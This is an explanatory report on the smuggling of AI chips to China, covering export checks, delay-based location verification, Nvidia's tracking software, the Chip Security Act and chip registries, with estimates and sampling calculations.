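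Monitoring data can also prompt an investigation. Commerce officials began to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres, after their monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity in 2024. They have not disclosed what the systems detected. The case is now a criminal investigation, but nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed, and the company denies wrongdoing.

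In none of these accounts did a routine end-use check (a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be) first expose the smuggling. That may be partly because prosecutors withhold details to protect informants and methods. Even so, the known successes came mostly from catching goods in transit, and only the seizures stopped any hardware, since charges brought after servers have arrived leave the computing power in China.

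### How much has reached China?

The three largest American cases add up to about $3 billion, but the total falls to about $1 billion if, in the Supermicro case, only the $510 million that prosecutors tie to specific weeks went to China. At $37,500 a chip, an eighth of the price of a $300,000 server, those totals correspond to about 80,000 and 26,000 chips. Both counts include chips that agents stopped, and both would be lower if the chips were newer, more expensive models.

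Estimates of the whole trade are higher and less precise. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on press reports and other indirect evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring.

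These figures can't be added together. The newspaper's three months overlap with the weeks when the Supermicro defendants allegedly shipped $510 million of servers, so the two figures may count some of the same machines. The think tank's estimate covers 2024, while the prosecuted shipments run from 2023 to 2025 and include failed attempts as well as deliveries.

The more basic problem is that prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught. To estimate the total, an analyst would have to divide the value of the cases by the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and nobody knows that share. Cases worth $3 billion would imply $6 billion of smuggling if investigators catch half of it, and $30 billion if they catch a tenth. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China how many more schemes there were like Hsu's, which had gone straight through the United States, where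 law enforcement is much more active than in Southeast Asia.

The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Relabelling chips in a warehouse takes several people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. A buyer who orders through a real cloud company, with a real data centre to show visitors, leaves less for an undercover agent to see. Prosecutions also lag behind the smuggling, so charges brought in 2026 are very weak evidence of how chips were smuggled that year.

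Counting one case that has not been charged or examined by a court would raise the $3 billion total by about two-thirds. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move around $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

Trade statistics are a poor alternative for estimating the scale of smuggling. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%. Most of the gap exists because multinational firms centralise their invoices in Singapore, so counting it as smuggling would produce an error of billions of dollars. The prosecuted cases are better used as a minimum estimate, which makes the very bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range hard to believe but provides no evidence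 about the top.

### Nvidia's case that smuggling doesn't pay

Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2025 that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, technically and economically, because the company services and supports only authorised products. Nvidia has an interest in this view, because the easier smuggling is, the stronger the case for making chip makers police their customers. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that US officials have found gaps in the company's checks.

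The technical point has some merit. A cluster of 8,000 to 14,000 chips would have four to seven interruptions a day at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run. Each interruption would probably last longer without Nvidia's engineers, spare parts and warranty replacements. Losing a fifth of its working time would reduce the cluster's output about as much as losing a fifth of its chips.

That makes smuggled servers less valuable, but the buyers seem to have thought them worth having anyway. The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran from 2023 into 2025 and sped up over that time. Its customers are unlikely to have kept ordering more if they could not get the first few hundred servers to work. They also bought complete servers, which need far less expert help than loose cards. At Meta's interruption rate, the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would together have one interruption every three or four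 days, which a couple of competent technicians could handle.

The cases don't show how well any of this hardware runs. No prosecutor has described a working cluster in China, and some of the servers may have gone to resellers or into small installations. If Nvidia is right about large clusters, smuggling helps a company that runs an existing model on a few hundred chips more than it helps one that trains a new model on tens of thousands. That would matter for policy, but the evidence for it comes mostly from Nvidia's own statements.

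### End-use checks and the people who do them

BIS carries out two main kinds of check. In a pre-licence check, officials look into the buyer before BIS decides whether to allow an export. In a post-shipment verification, they visit the buyer afterwards, compare the goods with the export papers and ask how the goods are being used. Export control officers stationed at US embassies do much of this work, with help from visiting agents and other embassy staff. The checks usually need the host government's cooperation. If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further exports harder. It can later add the buyer to the Entity List, which means those exports require a licence.

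According to the Keelung prosecutors, a seller's staff in Taiwan must visit the customer for any purchase of more than eight high-end AI servers. The alleged diversion of 74 servers happened while this rule was in force.

The government itself has few people to carry out checks abroad. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers overseas, and Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Nearly every alleged route in the table passes through that region. At two site visits a week, this officer would make about 100 a year, for aircraft parts, machine tools and every other controlled product as well as chips.

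An on-site check can still be useful when other evidence has identified the right address. In June 2025, after the Commerce Department had obtained Nvidia's sales records, BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. But the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

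More officers would help, but the dummy servers point to a weakness in the check itself. An inspector who compares serial numbers with a list is checking only the labels. If the Supermicro auditors had picked one box at random and switched the server on, a replica would have failed immediately. Random sampling also works when only part of a consignment is missing. If dummies have replaced 10% of the servers, testing 20 chosen at random finds at least one dummy with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a host will pick genuine servers.

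AI servers left sealed in a warehouse are suspicious, because they lose value quickly and a buyer who has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them has a strong reason to use them. Inspectors might therefore learn more from asking to see the servers running, on a site with enough power and cooling, than from counting boxes. Even a thorough visit establishes only where the servers are that day. They could be moved the following week, which is the main argument for having chips report their location between visits.

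## Can a chip show where it is after it has been sold?

Software could check a connected chip's location every day. The most promising test times how long the chip takes to answer a message, since an answer from far away can't arrive quickly. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends this method over satellite positioning because it is harder to fake. The timing test works well for proving that a chip is outside a forbidden country. It can't find a chip that has stopped answering or show who is using one that answers.

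### Timing a signed reply

The test needs a landmark, which is a server at a known location, and a secret key that the manufacturer stored in the chip.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back. This kind of reply is called attestation.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
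4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can record a reply in advance and play it back. Because the reply needs the key, another device can't answer in the chip's place. The distance follows from the speed of the signal:

greatest distance = (round-trip time − processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows the chip to be at most about 100 km from the landmark. IAPS writes the same bound using the one-way time, but measuring the round trip on the landmark's clock avoids relying on a clock inside the chip.

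The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign. The landmark can safely subtract only the minimum time that signing can take. If it subtracts 3 ms and the chip needed just 1 ms, the calculated distance is 200 km too short. The examples below subtract nothing, so they always overestimate the distance.

### A chip in Malaysia, tested from Singapore

Suppose a buyer declares a chip at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The round trip through fibre takes at least 3 ms. If the reply arrives within 5 ms, the chip is no more than 500 km from Singapore. Shenzhen and Hong Kong, in southern China, are about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. Even from the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, it would take at least 20 ms.

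| Round trip | Greatest distance | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Mainland China and Hainan, with a wide margin |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | Mainland China and Hainan |
| 22 ms | 2,200 km | Shenzhen and Hong Kong, but not Hainan |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Beijing, but not Shenzhen or Shanghai |

A 40 ms reply does not show whether the chip is in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a busy network. Both possibilities are realistic. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg reported finding servers in a Shanghai data centre, and that their maker, Gigabyte, then confirmed it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer.

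IAPS works through a similar case with measured times. A signal between Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and makes a Chinese location implausible. A signal from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 ms, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, so the test could not clear a chip there. The real distance is about 1,350 km, so the signal took more than three times the theoretical minimum over an ordinary connection. The difference in signal time between chips at their declared location and diverted chips can therefore be much larger in practice than the formula suggests.

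### Why an honest chip may answer slowly

A chip's reply cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the key is still in the chip. The owner can delay the reply, so a slow one only fails to prove that the chip is nearby. IAPS recommends treating slow replies that way, with a hard time limit beyond which the location stays unresolved.

Many honest replies would be slow, because internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks as much as geography. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York could pass through Stockholm and Munich and travel 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. IAPS also cites an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 ms could come from up to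 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the reply could come from anywhere.

Repeating the test removes some of these false alarms, because only the fastest reply matters. If congestion slows three replies in ten at random, the chance of ten slow replies in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Repetition doesn't help if the network always sends the traffic on a long detour. In that case, the monitor needs another landmark that is closer or on a different network.

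Regions closer to forbidden territory need more landmarks. IAPS thinks several landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul would need an answer within 6 ms. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there would need an answer within 1 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

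IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would cover the world and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes a higher estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 40 eight-GPU servers, so governments have little reason to accept more false alarms to save money on landmarks.

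A better connection than the public internet brings a chip's reply times closer to the theoretical minimum. Radio or laser links could in principle be faster than fibre, though IAPS doubts they would be practical. A cautious monitor can use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no equipment can exceed. The 5 ms reply from Malaysia then allows 750 km and still excludes China, but a 15 ms reply allows 2,250 km and no longer excludes Hainan. Close landmarks matter even more under this stricter rule, which IAPS expected to leave nearby chips uncleared often, perhaps more than half the time.

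Pinpointing a chip is harder than showing that it is outside China. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which manipulated delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping notice. Those manipulations added delay, so a strict time limit defeats them when checking only whether the chip could be in a forbidden country. The landmarks also need protection, because in another experiment IAPS cites, control of a third of them shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

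### What if someone extracts the key?

The test measures the distance to whichever device holds the chip's key. If someone with physical access extracts the key from the chip, another device near the landmark can answer promptly while the chip works in China. This is worse for the monitor than a slow reply, because the chip is falsely cleared and nobody has a reason to look further.

If each chip has its own key, extracting one key exposes only that chip, and a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. A flaw that let an attacker easily read the keys through software would remove this protection from every chip with the flaw. IAPS leaves most of the cryptographic design to later research.

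In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU by its hardware instead of by a key. A hardware fingerprint is a set of measurable quirks that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model. A monitor would record it before the sale and look for it again during the location test. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with "up to 100%" accuracy in what they call small-scale tests. The abstract gives no sample size, and "up to" suggests this was the best result, not the average.

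The error rate is hard to judge without knowing how many chips were tested. If the test covered 20 chips and identified every one, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. A perfect score on 1,000 chips would lower that limit to about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 300 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000. The fingerprint would also have to stay stable as a chip heats up and ages, and be hard for another machine to imitate. Fingerprinting is a promising answer to key extraction, but the published result is too limited to support an accusation of smuggling.

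### GPS, owners' reports and site visits

GPS is a poor alternative for chips in data centres. A receiver in the open can find its position to within a few metres, but satellite signals are weak indoors, and data centres are full of metal and electrical interference. The signals are also easy to fake. IAPS mentions researchers who did so with about $200 of equipment, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Internet addresses are also unreliable evidence of location, because ordinary privacy software can disguise them.

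| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness | With no internet link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay test | The key is within a certain distance | Slow replies are ambiguous; the key may have left the chip | Cannot run remotely |
| GPS | A position, accurate to about 3–100 m | Poor reception indoors; easy to fake | Can take a reading, but somebody must collect it |
| Owner's report | What the owner is willing to state | Depends on the owner's honesty | Works |
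| On-site audit | What is there on the day | Few inspectors; the hardware can move afterwards | Works |

An owner's report of a chip's location costs almost nothing, and a false one may give prosecutors an additional charge. But such reports would not have stopped the alleged Supermicro scheme, which relied on false documents.

Data centres with no internet link are the biggest gap in the remote test. A cluster can train a model without an outside connection, and some military or financial operators have good reasons not to have one. Their chips would not respond to the landmark, but neither would chips that were switched off, broken or in China. A missing response is therefore useful evidence only if someone has a list of the chips that should respond.

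An inspector could carry a landmark into an isolated site and connect it by cable. Attestation would then expose dummy servers immediately, because they have no key to sign with. The inspector could also challenge every chip in the building instead of a random sample of 20. Measuring reply times would still be useful, because a host that secretly forwarded the challenges to chips 300 km away would add at least 3 ms to each reply.

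This combination suits a treaty better than remote testing alone does. A government is better able than a dealer to extract keys or control the network, and IAPS says treaty verification may require provably secure hardware or software. A government would also have no reason to connect chips it had never declared.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has released software that can report where its chips are. When Reuters revealed the feature in December 2025, it was an option that customers could install. It could indicate which country a chip was operating in without using GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that Nvidia had demonstrated it only in private. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, and Nvidia offers it free to owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs.

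A small program on each server sends data about the chips' condition to an Nvidia cloud service. For attestation, the GPU signs measurements of its own configuration, and a second Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Customers can run this check daily or on demand. It proves that the GPU is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. Nvidia's technical introduction doesn't explain how the software establishes location, but press reports describe an estimate based on network delay.

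Cryptographic attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100 and H200 without attestation, but it doesn't support the A100. Those three models account for much of the hardware in the American smuggling cases. The limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence more than from the chips, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on H100s, with landmarks running on Google's ordinary cloud service.

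Until recently, installing the software was voluntary, so a customer planning to divert chips could decline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips).

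Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number was growing. Coverage is still small, since BIS approved nearly nine times as many Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone in the six months to May 2026. Nvidia gave neither a timetable for the requirement nor an explanation of how audits will verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The rule as announced also would not cover a front company that buys a few hundred chips and never claims to be a cloud provider. And Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware, so a chip could report the wrong country without anyone at Nvidia noticing.

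### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make this partly voluntary system mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026.

The Act would not necessarily require a location test. The committee's text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, hardware and periodic on-site audits, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections, sworn company statements and location signals as the options, and reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, found location signals cheapest. If Commerce chose audits, the Act could leave the existing system of visits largely unchanged.

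*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original bill. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the clauses, which show how much the deadlines slipped.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering to BIS | Within 180 days | Within one year |
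| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The duty also seems not to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are, because it applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.

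The reporting rule could produce many false alarms, because it would cover any case in which the mechanism still can't, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, confirm that nobody has diverted a chip. Suppose that ten of 1,000 foreign sites have sent their chips to China, and that 2% of the honest sites can't reply to a landmark fast enough. BIS would receive ten correct reports and about 20 false ones. If 10% of honest sites failed, it would receive 99 false ones. An export control officer who can make 100 visits a year could check all the reported sites in a few months in the first case, but would need more than a year in the second. The number of landmarks affects how many honest sites fail, so it may matter as much as the legal deadline, though the bill's critics and supporters rarely discuss it.

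The Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed by 4 December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* that Senator Tim Scott approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December, the last sign-off it needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. Eastland's anonymous sources described the changes to the Act as minimal. If the Act takes effect in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

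### Back doors and customer trust

Nvidia's main objection is that tracking would make customers distrust its chips. This concern had some basis. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown. In 2025 Nvidia responded to Chinese concerns by stating that its chips had no back doors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (which let someone disable a system remotely), and that both were bad ideas for GPUs. Foreign governments that see American chips as surveillance equipment may turn to a supplier outside Washington's control, such as Huawei.

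The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also doubted that tracking would work, and in March 2026 it called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

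The bill's sponsors reply that smuggling is already happening and that the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor who once designed computer chips, told Reuters that there were credible reports of large-scale smuggling. He later said that when he raised the technical requirements with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions about it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the bill would protect American industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

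The sponsors have the better case on feasibility. Nvidia now requires some customers to use software that verifies identity and location, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be impossible. Recent chips already contain the keys, so the first version would need new software but not a new processor. The industry is right, however, that nobody has tested at scale whether it would resist a determined smuggler.

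The back-door objection applies less to the delay test than to what may follow it. The test needs only a signed reply, and it doesn't expose the customer's data or the chip's exact address. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's software can't disable a GPU either. But the sponsors' plans give foreign customers reason to worry that tracking is the first step towards a kill switch. When Foster first described his plans to Reuters, they included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he intends to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence. IAPS also suggests that regulators could one day disable or slow chips that fail a location check.

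Nvidia also argues that the problem is too small to justify the trouble. In October 2026, according to Infobae, it dismissed the diversion found by officials and the press as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. The median outside estimate, 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, suggests otherwise.

### Location does not show who is using a chip

Even perfect location verification would not stop remote rentals, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur responds to a landmark server in 5 ms whether the person using it is in Malaysia or Beijing.

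Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. If that is true, it is good evidence against the allegation that Megaspeed shipped those chips to China, but it doesn't show who was using them.

Nvidia's software records how hard each GPU is working and how much power it draws. From this, an analyst could learn that 10,000 chips had run near full capacity for two months, which looks like a training run. The analyst would still need the operator's contracts and customer records to find out whose model it was.

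Nvidia has reportedly tried to limit foreign rentals through its own sales terms. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia staff verbally told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The cap would be a very loose security measure, because a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the level at which the US government now requires a licence.

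That licensing rule may soon have firmer legal backing. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote use that it considers a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The bill passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the new rental rules.

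Better location checks will probably push some buyers from smuggling chips to renting them. That would be an improvement for the US government, because a data centre operator can cut off a tenant the same day, while nobody can recall a chip that has been smuggled to Shanghai. But it only helps if the operator finds out who the tenant is before the tenant has trained a model and downloaded it, because after that the tenant no longer needs those chips.

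## Can every chip be accounted for from the factory onwards?

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who holds each chip from the factory to its final site. It could supply the list of chips that should respond to a location test. Such a record looks achievable for future chips, because nearly all of them will pass through a few factories. Chips already on the market are harder to account for, since public data link only about three-quarters of their computing power to a named company.

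### How a registry would work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of AI chips and their owners, which a group of governments would keep on everyone's behalf. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a similar system. The record of a chip could build up in six steps:

1. Inspectors at the chip factory count the finished silicon wafers, each of which holds dozens of large processors.
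2. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and joins each processor to its memory. Inspectors there check that every wafer arrived.
3. The maker tests the chips and gives each working one a permanent serial number. Inspectors count the rejects and watch the maker destroy them.
4. Each seller reports the transfer, and each buyer confirms receipt.
5. Somebody confirms that the chips have reached their declared site.
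6. The owner reports any chip that breaks or goes for scrap, and hands over the remains.

In Shavit's design, the last recorded holder is responsible for any chip that goes missing on the way to the buyer, so every company in the chain has a reason to insist on a receipt. If an owner later reports losing a large number of chips, the governments investigate.

Rejects matter because a factory could pass off working chips as failed ones. If it made a million processors and reported that 10% failed testing when the true figure was 8%, 20,000 working chips could leave the site as scrap.

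Inspectors can also compare the number of finished chips with the number of parts supplied to make them, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported a million finished chips, half a million stacks would be unexplained, enough for 100,000 more chips. Breakages would account for some of the missing stacks, but to hide the rest, a cheat would need false records at both a memory maker and the packaging plant.

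One of the accusations against Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, rests on a similar comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, mentions an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. With a registry that included confirmed arrivals, officials could make this comparison themselves.

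A registry still depends on what the holders report, so somebody has to check the entries against the hardware. In the Supermicro case, a registry would have correctly listed the Southeast Asian buyer as the owner, and it would have still listed that buyer after the servers had allegedly left for China.

### A few suppliers, and China

Counting AI chips is practical because they are made in so few places. Shavit found fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or better, which efficient AI chips need. The supply chain for the leading chips is even narrower, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, where no rival has comparable scale or yield. The three memory makers and ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, are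 bottlenecks too.

Shavit worried about the journey between the factory and the packaging plant because packaging was less concentrated. TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging reduces that worry for today's AI chips. Outsiders can already make rough estimates without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a tracker of how much advanced silicon, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use.

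Because chip production is concentrated, monitors also have a fallback. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production there, and in the worst case everywhere. Monitors would find out about new factories by tracking the chip-making machines.

China's own production weakens this arrangement. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share was only about 3% of the total for the five designers covered, but its shipments from that quarter would more than fill a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is as large as any threshold in the treaty proposals. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's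 official exports paused.

A registry that covered only TSMC's customers would miss AI chips made in China. Controlling EUV machines wouldn't solve this, because Chinese factories have made AI chips with older lithography equipment. Counting chips in China's factories would be no harder than in Taiwan's if Beijing let inspectors in, so the obstacle is political. Without that access, the other parties would have to estimate Chinese production from outside, and there is little public information. Epoch assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad.

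### Who owns the existing chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's ownership data to estimate how much existing hardware could be hidden. They refer to 20.2 million chips, but their figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since Epoch estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents make up roughly a quarter of the world total.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All leading AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
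| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 77.7% |
| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 16.6% |

The last two rows add up to the 4.5 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count as not traced to an owner. The total leaves out older hardware because Epoch AI tracks purchases only from 2022, and Google's chips only from 2023.

The "traced" chips seem to be simply those owned by seven large buyers, and Epoch did not follow any of them from the factory. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million chips. Adding Epoch's estimates of 550,000 for xAI and about 850,000 for CoreWeave, which rents out chips, gives 15.7 million. For Nvidia's chips, which are most of the total, Epoch mainly divided the company's sales using analysts' estimates of each customer's share, then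 compared the result with those customers' reported spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also cautions that ownership does not show where a chip is or who uses it.

Untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. Epoch's category of other owners includes Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents. It also includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, which may own most of the remaining Nvidia hardware, and national computing projects in countries such as Canada, France and the UK. Most of these owners would appear in tax and customs records that Epoch can't see.

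Some of the untraced chips are probably hidden, though. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of them came from the chips it credits to Nvidia's largest customers, so they should be among the 3.36 million in the "other" category. If so, between about a tenth and a half of that category is in China illegally. The upper estimate is four times the 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia has officially sold to Chinese customers since 2022.

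Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. This is their judgement rather than a calculation from a list of owners, and Epoch's data are too coarse to confirm it. Epoch's range for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million gap, for one cooperative company, is larger than the estimated remainder.

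They use the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That may be reasonable if a smuggler is hiding the chips, but it is too low if a government is. A state could order a company with well-documented chips to move some of them to a secret site. The 1.12 million attributed to Chinese customers have no named owner, and China is one of the states that any agreement would have to monitor.

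The balance is also out of date, because it stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Voronoi's figures imply sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If growth has continued at the same rate, sales in 2026 will add about 33 million and bring the total above 50 million. The "other" category would grow to nearly 9 million if it kept its share.

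Chinese companies' holdings have also risen quickly, from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. In October 2026, Epoch used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. The 10% figure counts chips by location, while the 5.5% figure counts them by owner and covers a different period, so the difference between them is not a measure of smuggling.

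### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Nobody could examine tens of millions of chips every year, but a random sample can reveal a large diversion. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all n checks do so, and the inspector finds none missing, is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a registry of one million chips.

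| Chips missing | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 300 | About 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing, and for a given share the size of the registry hardly matters. But a cheat needs a certain number of chips to build a cluster, however large the registry is. Ten thousand missing chips are 1% of a million but only 0.1% of ten million, so detecting the loss takes ten times as many checks in the larger registry.

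The formula holds only if inspectors draw individual chips at random from the whole registry. Testing many chips at a few sites is much weaker. Suppose 1% of chips are missing, and all of them belong to one of 100 equally large sites. An inspector who tests 30 chips at each of ten random sites makes 300 checks but has only a 10% chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. Drawing 300 chips from the full list restores the 95% chance, but the inspector may have to travel to about 95 sites. Shavit suggests that owners could instead remove any data storage from the selected chips and send them to a neutral location. Some owners might prefer this to having inspectors in the building.

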